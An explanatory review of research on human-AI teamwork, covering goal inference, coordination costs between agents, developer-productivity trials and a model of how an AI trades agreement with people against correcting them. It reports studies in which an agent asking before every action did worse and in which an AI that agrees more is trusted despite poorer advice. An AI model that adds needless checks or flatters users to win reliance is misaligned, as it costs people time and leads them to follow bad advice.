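A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place. The person's next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. The robot assumes that the person builds as well as possible and picks at random between equally good moves.

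Suppose the person wants A, but the robot puts the probability of A at only 0.2. The person places a block at the side. This was certain if the goal was A and had a 50% chance if it was B, so the robot updates its belief to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot still assigns B a higher probability and completes it. It would also complete B if the person placed the block on top. Whenever the robot's initial belief in B is above two-thirds, no move by the person can stop it from building the wrong thing.

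The paper's remedy is a robot that expects the person's actions to be deliberate signals. It infers that someone who wanted B would have chosen the top to avoid confusion, so it takes the side block as a sign of A. Both robots try to serve the person's goal and learn from the person's actions, but they interpret those actions differently. An AI can therefore try to serve someone's goals and still pursue the wrong ones until it is too late.

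### A partner with the right goals and the right answer

Players in the reconnaissance game could manage well enough alone, whereas Lee (2024) used a problem that most people could not solve perfectly without help. The study was a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*. The 132 participants each played a doctor who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic, and severity of their condition.

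Lee asked participants to get the highest possible total while keeping their relationship points at least 10 above their profit points. Each point short of that gap reduced the total by 10%, so a total of 150 with a gap of 9 became 135.

After choosing their patients, participants saw the totals for a fictional partner's selection, but not which patients it included. Lee described this partner as either a person or an automated system. Participants could keep their own selection or take the partner's. The goal-aligned partner always offered the best possible selection. The misaligned partner's selection had an equally high total, but it favoured the wrong kind of points and missed the target.

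Of the 66 people with an aligned partner, 39 accepted its selection, while none of the 66 with a misaligned partner did. By the end, 44 people in the aligned groups had the best possible selection, compared with 8 in the misaligned groups. Of those 39 who accepted, 24 delegated to the supposed human and 15 to the automated system, but the difference was not significant in Lee's test. Some participants said they had accepted the human's selection to spare that person's feelings.

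The aligned partner was also designed to be right, so the result of 44 against 8 is weaker evidence for goal alignment than it first appears. Before they saw any advice, 10 people in the aligned groups and 8 in the misaligned groups had found the best selection themselves, so the groups started out about equal. The aligned groups finished ahead because they could copy a perfect answer. The experiment did not test whether people would have done well with a partner that shared their goals but was bad at the puzzle.

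The "aligned" partner also did not always share the person's goals. About a third of participants (42 of 132) set their own goals despite the instructions. Of these, 38 gave priority to the sickest patients, and several said this was what a doctor should do. Their selections scored about 146 on average, out of a possible 153. If the partner had adopted their goals, it would have recommended a selection with a lower score. That would be a worse outcome by Lee's points, but not necessarily by what the participant thought a doctor owed to patients.

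### People prefer an AI that serves their goals

The evidence about how people feel is much more consistent. In *Understanding successful human–AI teaming*, Attig, Winzer and colleagues (2026) asked 182 people to check short encyclopaedia articles for errors with four chatbots. A companion paper, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), describes how the chatbots differed. One only corrected errors, and another also added sources for its corrections. A third corrected errors but also simplified the text, which conflicted with what the user wanted. The fourth did not help with the errors at all.

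People rated the chatbot that added sources higher than the one that kept strictly to the request, and higher than those that worked against the goal or failed to meet it. They welcomed initiative as long as it did not undermine their goal. But the ratings measured qualities such as warmth, competence and trustworthiness, not whether the corrected articles contained fewer mistakes.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) studied a related preference, how much an AI agent should do without being asked. When the content was equally good, people chose the agent that matched the user's preference in 88.3% of comparisons. Their trust fell when an agent repeatedly did too much or too little, and it did not always recover when the agent again behaved as requested. If trust works this way, people may trust an adaptive AI less because of its early mistakes, long after it has learned what they want.

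None of this shows that the work gets better. In another experiment with a similar split, Amitai and Mirsky (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, found that showing people the AI's guess about their goal did not significantly improve their performance.

### Building a house with an assistant

The Minecraft assistant trained by Laidlaw and colleagues is the best recent evidence that goal alignment can improve a task outcome. They trained it through an assistance game, in which the human and the AI share a goal that only the human knows. The goal was to build a particular house out of more than 10^400 possible ones, so the assistant could not check each one against the player's moves.

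A neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each location and what the player is likely to do next. The assistant uses these estimates to simulate different moves before it chooses one. It can help before it knows the whole plan, because some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, require little knowledge of the finished house.

In tests with simulated builders, an assistant's usefulness depended heavily on working out the builder's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues first used PPO, a standard learning method, to train an assistant with the same reward as the builder, so the two nominally had identical goals. This assistant built 0% of the house, and the builder needed 203 actions, compared with 200 when working alone. An assistant trained with the new method built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions to 158.

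In another test, the researchers removed the part of the new assistant's network that let it remember earlier moves. Its contribution fell from about 25% of the house to roughly nothing. Without memory, the assistant could not work out the plan from what the builder had done, so sharing the builder's reward function was practically no help.

They then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person had a different house and built it five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained mainly to imitate people, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. The new assistant reduced the number of building actions people had to take, and it scored 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one.

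Goal alignment showed up in the outcome here but not in the reconnaissance game. One likely reason is that the Minecraft assistant did part of the work. Players could ignore the reconnaissance robot's advice without penalty. But when an assistant lays blocks itself, it saves the player work if it guesses the plan correctly and leaves extra blocks to remove if it guesses wrong. Another difference is that the outcome in Minecraft was the player's effort, and it is easier to reduce effort than to improve the quality of a decision.

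Still, this comparison does not isolate the effect of goal alignment. With simulated builders, the imitation-trained assistant contributed only about 3% of the structure, so it was closer to a partner that did nothing than to one with the wrong aims. The new assistant was better at both inferring the plan and acting on it, and the comparison with people cannot separate the effects of these two improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a version that knew the full plan from the start or one that pursued a slightly different plan, so they could not measure how much a given improvement in alignment helped the team.

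## What does coordination cost when the goal is already shared?

The Minecraft assistant was useful only as far as it could work out which house the player wanted. But an AI can know the goal perfectly and still be a bad partner, because it and the human also have to settle who does what, and when. Carroll, Shah and colleagues showed this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Every soup earns both of them 20 points, so their goals are identical.

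Some of the AI cooks had learned by playing with copies of themselves or with other AI cooks in training. They did very well with partners like that, but much worse with a simulated human player that Carroll and colleagues had built from recordings of people, because they had picked up habits that people don't share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected all traffic to go one way round, and kept colliding with their partner until the partner gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and would stand waiting for their partner to serve soup from it while the partner was filling the other.

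Training an AI against copies of itself works far better in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's blunder can only help the AI. In a cooperative game, a blunder hurts both players, and so does a sensible move that the other player did not expect. In one example from the paper, the AI makes a move that would earn the pair 8 points with the matching reply, but the human replies differently and they get 1 point.

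Carroll and colleagues then trained another AI cook with a simulated human as its partner. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one of the three kinds of AI. The new cook scored significantly better overall, leading in three kitchens and roughly matching the best alternative in the other two. Its lead was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned the other agents' habits and worked around them. If so, people were doing some of the work of coordination themselves, and the score would not include that effort.

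*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains AI cooks with many different partners in many different kitchens, and reports that they coordinate better than cooks trained by earlier methods. Its tests included 73 people playing with six kinds of AI in two of the original kitchens.

### Anticipating what a partner will infer

An AI trained with recorded human play treats a person's behavior as independent of what the AI does, but people watch their partner and adjust. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, built an AI that accounts for this.

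In one paper's example, a person and an AI need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. Each must fetch one of the tools, and they cannot talk. Suppose the person is 3 steps from the hydrant and 4 from the extinguisher, while the AI is 3 steps from the hydrant and 8 from the extinguisher (these distances are invented). If the AI assumes that the person will take the nearest tool whatever the AI does, it will go for the extinguisher, and they will have both tools after 8 steps. If the AI heads for the hydrant instead, the person may notice and go for the extinguisher, and they will have both after 4. But if the person misreads the AI's move, both will arrive at the hydrant.

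Yu and colleagues predicted what a person would infer by assuming that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which the reconnaissance robot also used to estimate a player's weights. This method requires a model of which moves a person would expect. A neural network trained on human play predicted 79% of new players' moves, compared with 45% for a model that assumed everyone takes the shortest path.

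In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues assigned 400 people to five kinds of AI, and each person played 30 games. The games used a grid where each player could reach two goals, a star and a triangle. The pair earned points only if both reached the same shape without colliding. Nobody told the person which shape to choose. The AI that modelled people's beliefs as well as their behaviour did significantly better than the others. An AI that modelled only behaviour still did better than one trained with copies of itself (p < 0.0001 for both comparisons).

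All five AIs had the same reward as the person, so the experiment varied how well the AI anticipated its partner, not goal alignment. In simulations with partners who inferred the AI's intentions, the belief-aware AI scored 0.77 and the AI that modelled only behaviour scored 0.66. With partners who ignored what the AI was doing, the belief-aware AI scored 0.58 and the behaviour-only AI scored 0.63. An AI that relies on people to notice its hints can therefore do worse than one that models only behaviour when people don't notice them.

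People often miss hints. In a separate test, 300 participants watched recorded moves and guessed which of two goals a player was heading for. They were right only about 55% to 60% of the time with ordinary AI players, barely better than chance. They did significantly better when Yu and colleagues had trained the AI to make its goal obvious.

### Telling people what the AI thinks they want

An AI can display its guess about the person's goal instead of relying on hints. Amitai and Mirsky tested this in a game with 279 participants. The person controls a worker who must walk to one of four stations. An AI fetcher has to work out which station, collect the right tool and bring it there. They measured performance by the number of steps until the two met, where fewer is better. One group could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see this by pressing a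 button, and a third could not see it at all.

The three groups performed almost identically (F = 0.036, p = 0.965). The F statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and would average about 1 if the display had no effect. Assuming groups of equal size, the display accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in performance. By a rough calculation, a difference of more than a third of a standard deviation between any two groups is also unlikely. The groups did not differ significantly in completion time, satisfaction or reported workload.

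People's written comments did differ. In the group without the display, 36% described being confused by the fetcher, while 49% of the group that always had it described deliberately trying to steer the fetcher. Amitai and Mirsky conclude that the display improved how people perceived the collaboration, but the satisfaction scores do not support this. The comments are weaker evidence because ChatGPT sorted them into themes and one researcher checked the result.

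Why didn't the information help? Amitai and Mirsky suggest that it may have overloaded people at critical moments, too briefly to affect their average workload ratings. It may also have told people little that they could use. Whenever the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales the rest. It commits to a station once the probability passes 0.95. If two stations remain and are equally likely, one step away from the first raises the second to

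0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.952

The person can then see the fetcher set off. The most a person can do to help is take an unambiguous path, and 40% of people without the display said they were already trying to signal their station early. A display might help more in a task where the AI's misunderstanding stays hidden until it is hard to fix.

### The collaboration tax

In these games it is hard to separate the cost of coordination from the difficulty of the task. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, separated them by using puzzles that one AI model can usually solve alone. They gave one copy of a model all the facts. They then divided the same facts between two copies, so that neither had enough to solve the puzzle, and let them talk. The tax is the difference in score:

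tax = score of one model with all the facts − score of two copies with half each

In one puzzle, each copy sees about half the squares of a maze, and the two must agree on a route. A program scores the answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The single model gets one chance to review its answer, which makes the comparison fairer because a partner's messages also prompt a model to reconsider its answer. Sun and colleagues ran 11 models from seven providers on 32 tasks, 50 times each.

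On average, the pairs scored 28% lower than the single model. The gap depended heavily on the type of task. Spatial tasks involve finding routes through mazes or maps. Relational tasks involve identifying connections, such as who is whose ancestor in a family tree. Constraint tasks, such as scheduling meetings, involve arranging things to satisfy a set of rules.

| Task family | One model, all the facts | One model, both halves | Two copies, half each | Average share of score lost by pairs |
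|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 15% |

The middle column, which matters most for the interpretation, shows how one model performed when it received both partial descriptions in the same awkward form as the pair and had to combine them by itself. Its performance dropped very little, so between 80% and 86% of the tax came from doing the work jointly, and only the remainder came from the difficulty of combining the descriptions.

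When working in pairs, all 11 models lost the most performance on spatial tasks and the least on constraint tasks, and more capable models lost less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on constraint tasks. This is possible only because real models are imperfect, since a perfect solver with all the facts could never do worse than a pair. Stronger models have appeared since, so the loss may now be smaller.

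### Where the conversations failed

Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations and sorted the failures into four stages:

- **Grounding:** an agent states something that neither of them has seen. In one street-map puzzle, an agent swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls in its half. Its partner corrected some other coordinates but not the walls, so the imaginary walls shaped the route they agreed on.
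- **Querying:** neither agent asks for what it lacks. In a logic puzzle with six clues each, two agents took turns announcing clues and never asked for one. They filled in 1 of the 12 cells correctly.
- **Integration:** the agents never put their halves together. One pair agreed on the first step through a maze and ended the conversation after four messages.
- **Re-derivation:** an agent accepts an answer without reworking it. One agent drew a combined map with a wall on a certain square, proposed a route through that square, and ended the conversation before its partner could check.

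About two-thirds of failed conversations went wrong at two or more stages, while 13% went wrong at none. An AI judge classified the conversations, and it agreed fairly well with the majority view of four human experts, though less well on re-derivation.

These problems might describe the failure without causing it, so Sun and colleagues tried to fix each stage. They told the agents to cite the source of every claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and rework the answer before finishing. These instructions closed 38% of the gap on average, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. They closed 27% for spatial tasks, 41% for relational tasks and 53% for constraint tasks, but the last two estimates are very uncertain.

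Leaving out the instruction to rework the answer cut the improvement from 38% to 10%. Leaving out the instruction to combine the facts cut it only to 36%, even though failure to combine them had been the best single predictor of the tax. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking of the stages is uncertain, but the results show why a good predictor of failure may not be the best thing to fix.

The instructions also made the conversations longer, with 43% more text despite fewer turns. Without the instructions, the pairs in this test scored 0.40 on average, compared with about 0.62 for pairs across all 11 models, so the instructions may help stronger models less.

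### From pairs of AIs to people

Sun and colleagues' experiments involved no humans, and the tasks were puzzles with a single correct grading rule, so the 28% is not an estimate of how much a person and an AI lose by working together.

The four kinds of failure are more likely to carry over. Sun and colleagues took the stages from research on how people establish common ground in conversation and describe equivalents in shared programming. An agent may refer to a function that doesn't exist, guess what a colleague's code returns instead of asking, start editing before anyone has stated how the changes fit together, or approve a change because its description is confidently worded. Something similar already happens between people and AI. In many of the Claude.ai conversations described earlier, a question from the AI might have cleared up a vague request.

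Coordination would probably be hard for people in different ways than it is for models. Two copies of a model can easily exchange thousands of words, but a person has to read them. A busy person may also skip the checking stage. But someone who knows the street may immediately notice that a wall is imaginary.

In the experiment, the obvious remedy is to give one model all the facts. A person working with an AI can do the same if what they know is in a document the AI could read, but not if it is a doctor's impression of a patient or a designer's sense of what a client will accept, because nobody can convey that in full. In those cases the single model's score is still a useful measure of what is lost, but the pair had no way to give one party all the knowledge.

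### When collaboration pays for itself

Whether to work together depends on what the partners gain as well as what they lose. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, express this as a simple sum:

net utility = collaboration advantage − collaboration cost

The advantage is how much better the team does than its best member alone. The cost is the time, messages and mental effort spent coordinating. Emami and colleagues call this a toy model, and it can't be used to determine whether the advantage exceeds the cost until someone expresses both in the same unit.

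Suppose an editor and an AI look for mistakes in a long manual. The better of them would find 90 alone, and together they find 100. If each extra mistake is worth $40, working together gains them $400. If the editor's time costs $50 an hour, they break even at 8 hours of coordination and are $150 ahead at 5 hours.

If the editor works instead with an AI that agrees with their judgements more often, the two have less to argue about. Coordination therefore takes only 1 hour, but they find only 3 extra mistakes instead of 10. All these figures are invented.

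| Value of each extra mistake found | Net utility, lower agreement | Net utility, higher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 10 × $40 − $250 = $150 | 3 × $40 − $50 = $70 |
| $20 | 10 × $20 − $250 = −$50 | 3 × $20 − $50 = $10 |

The editor should prefer the AI that disagrees more when a mistake costs $40, but when a mistake costs $20, only the more agreeable AI is worth using. The partners and the manual are the same in both cases, so whether net utility rises or falls with alignment can depend on the stakes.

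It is also easy to count the same loss twice in this sum. If a misunderstanding makes the pair overlook a mistake, it has already reduced the advantage and should not be counted again as a cost. The collaboration tax is a loss of this kind, since Sun and colleagues measured it in the quality of the answers. The extra text that their instructions produced counts as a cost.

Emami and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating how much coordination itself hurts performance. An AI agent carried out ten research projects, from the initial idea to the report, and scored 0.39 on average. When they gave it a way to ask the user questions and encouraged it to do so, it asked only one question across all ten projects and scored 0.36. When they made it ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24. The replies were automatic messages telling it to continue, so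 the agent had to keep asking but got no information in return. Answers from a real scientist might have raised the score by more than the asking lowered it. Ten projects is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that more consultation is always safer.

### How the structure of the task changes the sum

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured both the gains and the losses from coordination by comparing a single AI agent with four kinds of team. They used six sets of tasks and nine models, for 260 combinations in total. The agents in each team worked towards the same result. Teams and single agents had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget.

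The teams differed in how they communicated. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator, agents in decentralised teams talked as equals, and hybrid teams combined the two.

| Task | Worst team compared with one agent | Best team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
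| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for instance, the average score rose from 0.35 for one agent to 0.63 for a centralised team. In the Minecraft tasks, it fell from 0.57 for one agent to 0.17 for independent teams.

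Judging by the agents' records, the likely reason is that only some tasks can be usefully divided. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Financial analysis has parts that can be done at the same time. A single agent went through news and company filings one after another and ran out of room to look at any of them thoroughly, while a team could divide them up.

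Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. A capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordinating remains. On office tasks, though, the single agent scored 0.63 and decentralised teams still improved on it by 6%. The full statistical model, which includes several measures of coordination, explains about 37% of the variation in performance. It is better at predicting the best arrangement for a task, which it did correctly for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

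*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) concludes that efficiency does not rise linearly as a team gets more agents, and that a clear structure helps limit the extra coordination.

These results come from teams of AIs with a fixed computing budget, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a person joins an AI. When Kim and colleagues split a task among several agents, each agent had less computing power. A person who joins an AI adds time and knowledge to whatever the AI already had, and may also be able to do something that no number of AI agents could.

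In other tasks, too, a partner can save time if two parts can proceed separately and someone can check how they fit together, but mostly adds explanations if every step depends on the one before. This holds even when the goal is shared. The Minecraft teams were all trying to craft the same item, and they did worse than one agent in every arrangement.

### The time people spend directing and checking

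Much of a person's coordination effort is the time spent explaining the job and checking the result. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides this effort into specifying what is wanted, verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into parts. Liang models a task as a series of decisions and considers how many of them the AI can get right without being told.

One of Liang's simulations shows how alignment could reduce the cost. Let M be the share of the person's intentions that the AI can infer for itself. Explaining a decision costs 1 unit of effort, and checking it costs 0.05, so the average effort per decision is

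(1 − M) × 1 + 0.05

If the AI can infer nothing, 1,000 decisions take about 1,050 units of effort. They take about 150 if it can infer 90% of them, and about 60 if it can infer 99%. Better alignment removes almost all of the explaining, but checking still accounts for 50 of those last 60 units.

The floor comes from Liang's assumption that checking always takes the same effort, so the simulation can't show whether such a floor exists in practice. Automatic tests, for example, can make software easier to check. A person who trusts the AI may also check less, but needs experience of its work to know whether that trust is justified. Still, the model shows that a closer match can steadily reduce effort without improving the finished work.

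METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure the total time real work takes with and without AI. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The time to finish a task included time spent writing instructions and dealing with the AI's output.

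The developers in the trial took about 19% longer with AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. The trial did not measure or vary alignment, and the developers were presumably trying to get the AI to do exactly what they wanted. It shows that using a helpful tool can take more time than it saves without the user noticing.

That result describes the tools of early 2025, and METR no longer treats it as a guide to current ones. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that the data was unreliable and that the refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was.

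An experiment can underestimate how much AI speeds up developers if those it helps most refuse to work without it. Suppose AI makes half of all developers 40% faster and the other half 10% faster, for an average of 25%. If everyone in the first half refuses to take part, the experiment will find a gain of only 10%. METR, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but said its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, therefore warns against posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain.

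In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Dubach reports that later METR estimates had not settled the size of the gain by October 2026. Dubach argues that faster code generation does not guarantee faster delivery, because teams still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. If reviewers are already overloaded, an AI that writes exactly the code its user asked for can lengthen the queue. Dubach therefore sees more value in tools that catch errors and give reviewers context than in tools that generate more code.

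## Can one AI both agree with people and correct them?

An AI that catches errors has to contradict people sometimes, but they may stop listening if it does so too often. An AI that always agrees with them may keep their trust, but it can't improve their decisions. Amin and colleagues model this trade-off mathematically and argue that a single AI usually cannot both correct people and keep their trust well. Their model concerns judgement agreement, and the outcome is the accuracy of the final decision, which the person always makes.

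### Training an AI for the team

Developers usually train an AI to be right as often as possible on its own. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argued that this is the wrong goal when a person makes the final decision. In their model, the person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone, which takes effort. Suppose a right answer adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and solving the case alone subtracts half a point for the effort. Someone who always solves cases correctly should then accept the AI's answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be correct. Raising that chance from 55% to 70% doesn't help, because the person will still solve the case alone.

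Bansal and colleagues retrained models to maximise the team's expected score. The expected score usually rose, but the score based on actual right and wrong answers fell on all four real-world datasets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths. These tests also used a formula in place of a real person.

That formula uses the AI's confidence. Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024), used the person's confidence instead. They assumed that people keep their own answer when they feel sure enough and otherwise take the AI's. They therefore trained the AI to concentrate on the cases where people feel unsure, by giving those cases more weight. Amin and colleagues then added trust, since an unsure person may still ignore the AI's advice.

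### The confidence-gated reliance model

In the newer model, a confident person always keeps their own answer. An unsure person follows the AI with the probability described earlier, here called r, and otherwise keeps their own answer:

r = 1 − disagreement on confident cases

Suppose a doctor feels confident about 100 scans and the AI contradicts her on 20 of them. When she is unsure about another scan, she follows the AI 80% of the time, whether or not it was right about those 20.

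Let H be the person's error rate on the unsure cases when working alone, and M the AI's error rate on the same cases. The team's error rate on those cases is

r × M + (1 − r) × H = H − r × (H − M)

The right-hand side shows that the AI's contribution is its advantage over the person, H − M, multiplied by how often the person follows it. The AI therefore contributes nothing if the person never follows it or if it is no better than the person.

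Amin and colleagues write the loss over all cases as

L(team) = L(confident, human) + L(unsure, AI) + [L(unsure, human) − L(unsure, AI)] × disagreement

The first term is the person's own error on cases where they are confident, which the AI can't change. The second is the error that would remain if the person always followed the AI when unsure. The last is the extra error caused by lost trust. An overall error rate requires weighting the errors on confident and unsure cases by how common those cases are.

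The last term also means that disagreement adds more error when the AI is more accurate. If the person errs on 50% of unsure cases and the AI on 20%, another 10 percentage points of disagreement add 3 points of error, compared with only 1 point if the AI errs on 40%.

### Three AIs for the same person

Take a person who errs on half of the unsure cases when working alone, and three invented AIs:

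| Agreement on confident cases | AI's error on unsure cases | Team's error on unsure cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32% |
| 80% | 25% | 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 50% = 41% |

The team does best with the AI whose agreement with the person is in the middle. The AI that agrees least, at 60%, gives better advice, but the person ignores it too often. The person nearly always follows the AI that agrees most, at 90%, but its advice is poor. As agreement rises, the team's error therefore falls and then rises.

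In this example, each extra point of agreement would help if the AI's error stayed at 20%. The harm comes from the accuracy a developer gives up to increase agreement. Raising agreement from 60% to 80% is still worthwhile as long as the AI's error stays below 27.5%. But if the AI were worse than the person on the unsure cases, more agreement would itself be harmful because it would lead the person to follow bad advice.

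### The trade-off theorem

The example assumes that agreement costs accuracy. Amin and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which it must. Training a model means adjusting its internal settings in small steps to reduce some measure of error. They consider two such measures, disagreement with people on the confident cases and mistakes on the unsure ones. Let T be the rise in the second for each unit of reduction in the first, when the model takes the step that reduces disagreement fastest. Then

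T ≥ [c / (2α − 1)] × (d_c / d_a) × (−cos φ)

Here α is the person's accuracy when confident. The distances d_c and d_a measure how far the model's settings are from the best ones for correcting people and for agreeing with them, respectively. The constant c compares how sharply the two error measures curve, and φ is the angle between their gradients, the directions in which each measure rises fastest.

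Whether the theorem guarantees a conflict depends on the angle φ between the two objectives. If they point in opposed directions, cos φ is negative and T must be positive, so more agreement brings more mistakes. If they point the same way, the bound on T is negative, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a conflict.

When the objectives conflict, the bound grows as α, the accuracy of confident people, falls. The bound is inversely proportional to 2α − 1, which is 0.9 when α is 95% and 0.2 when α is 60%, so it is 4.5 times as large at 60%. It grows without limit as α approaches 50%. If the objectives still conflict at the best settings for agreement, the bound also grows without limit as the model approaches those settings, so the last few points of agreement reduce correction the most.

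The factor 2α − 1 comes from a simpler result about questions with two possible answers. If L is the AI's error rate on the confident cases, and its mistakes are independent of the person's, then

disagreement = α × L + (1 − α) × (1 − L)

A perfect AI disagrees on 10% of cases with a person who is 90% accurate. Cutting an AI's error rate by 10 percentage points reduces disagreement by 8 points if the person is 90% accurate, but by only 2 points if the person is 60% accurate.

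The independence assumption matters because an AI trained to copy people's answers may copy their mistakes too, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the formula generally fails when the two share errors. When the formula holds, the AI that agrees most with people when they are confident is the one that is most accurate on those cases. The theorem is then about a model that can't be accurate both where people are confident and where they are unsure, not about having to choose between pleasing people and telling them the truth. A model with no errors in either situation would agree 90% of the time with a person who is 90% accurate, and it would correct every mistake that person made when unsure, as long as they followed its advice.

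Amin and colleagues' simulation of college admissions shows how such a conflict can arise. For privileged applicants, whom the simulated evaluators judge confidently, the right decision depends 75% on a test score and 25% on grades. For underprivileged applicants, the weights are reversed. An applicant with 0.7 on the test and 0.2 on grades scores 0.575 under the first rule, above the pass mark of 0.5, but 0.325 under the second.

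A single model given only the score and the grades has to treat both applicants alike. Moving it towards the rule for the confident cases made it worse on the others, and the damage grew faster when the confident evaluators were less accurate. But a flexible model that was also given each applicant's group could apply both rules, so some of the conflict comes from information the single model lacks.

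### Two specialists instead of one

Amin and colleagues propose training two models and choosing between them case by case. The aligned model learns from people's own answers, mainly on cases where they tend to be confident. The complementary model learns from the correct answers, mainly on cases where people tend to be unsure. Ideally, the system would show a confident person the aligned model's answer and an unsure person the complementary model's.

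A system rarely knows how confident a person feels, so the researchers propose showing the answer from whichever model is more confident. They prove that this comes close to the ideal routing under certain conditions. The most demanding condition is that the aligned model be at least as confident as the other model whenever the person is confident.

They also prove a lower bound on how much the pair improves on the best single model, using a combined measure of disagreement on confident cases and error on unsure ones:

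gain ≥ (2α − 1) × μ × p(1 − p) × D² / 2

In this formula, p is the share of confident cases, D is the distance between the two models' best settings, and μ is a minimum curvature. Two specialists help most when both kinds of case are common. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the cases are confident and 0.09 when 90% are.

The guaranteed gain shrinks as confident people become less accurate, which is also when the trade-off for a single model gets worse. When confident people are right only half the time (α = 50%), an AI with independent errors disagrees with them half the time however accurate it is, so a model that specializes in agreeing with them has nothing to learn.

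### Dogs, golf balls and simulated people

For a more realistic test, Amin and colleagues used photographs of five easily recognised objects, such as golf balls and parachutes, and five dog breeds, which are harder to identify. Many people can't tell an Australian terrier from a border terrier, for example.

Amin and colleagues tested these AIs with simulated people. They based the simulated decisions on 4,644 annotations that 206 people had made of 500 images, without AI help, in an earlier study by Mahmood and colleagues. They treated agreement among the annotators as a stand-in for confidence and trained a network to estimate it for the other images. The simulated people always followed the reliance rule, so the test can show what follows from the rule, but not whether the rule is right.

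The human alone was right on 65.1% of images. In the table, the behaviour-aware AI is a single model trained to minimise the team loss itself.

| AI | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Behaviour-aware | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialists, routed by their own confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The human and the aligned AI together did 4.4 points worse than the human alone. The formula predicts this for a trusted adviser that is worse than the person on the hard cases. The complementary AI was also less accurate than the human, but the team did better than either one alone.

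The routed pair produced the best team, but the pair would have scored 7.5 points higher without the human. That team therefore failed the stricter test of synergy, which requires a team to beat both partners. The behaviour-aware AI's team passed, beating its better partner by almost 6 points.

The routed pair's higher accuracy also complicates its comparison with the single models. Amin and colleagues stopped training early, when a model reached about 65% accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute. The two specialists were each below that level, but together they reached 82.6%. Without a single AI of the same accuracy as a control, it is impossible to say how much of the team's gain came from balancing agreement and correction, and how much came from better advice overall.

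### Does trust come from agreement?

Amin and colleagues base their rule partly on *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021). In the first of its three experiments, 301 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel confident about. The AI gave the same answer as most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right 70% of the time in every group. Everyone then got identical advice on 10 cases where people tend to be unsure.

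Nobody learned how accurate the AI was. People it had agreed with more often were more likely to switch to its answer, with a difference of about half a standard deviation between the lowest- and highest-agreement groups. Higher agreement increased reliance on both right and wrong advice. This supports the idea behind the rule, but it doesn't show that 90% agreement leads people to follow the advice 90% of the time.

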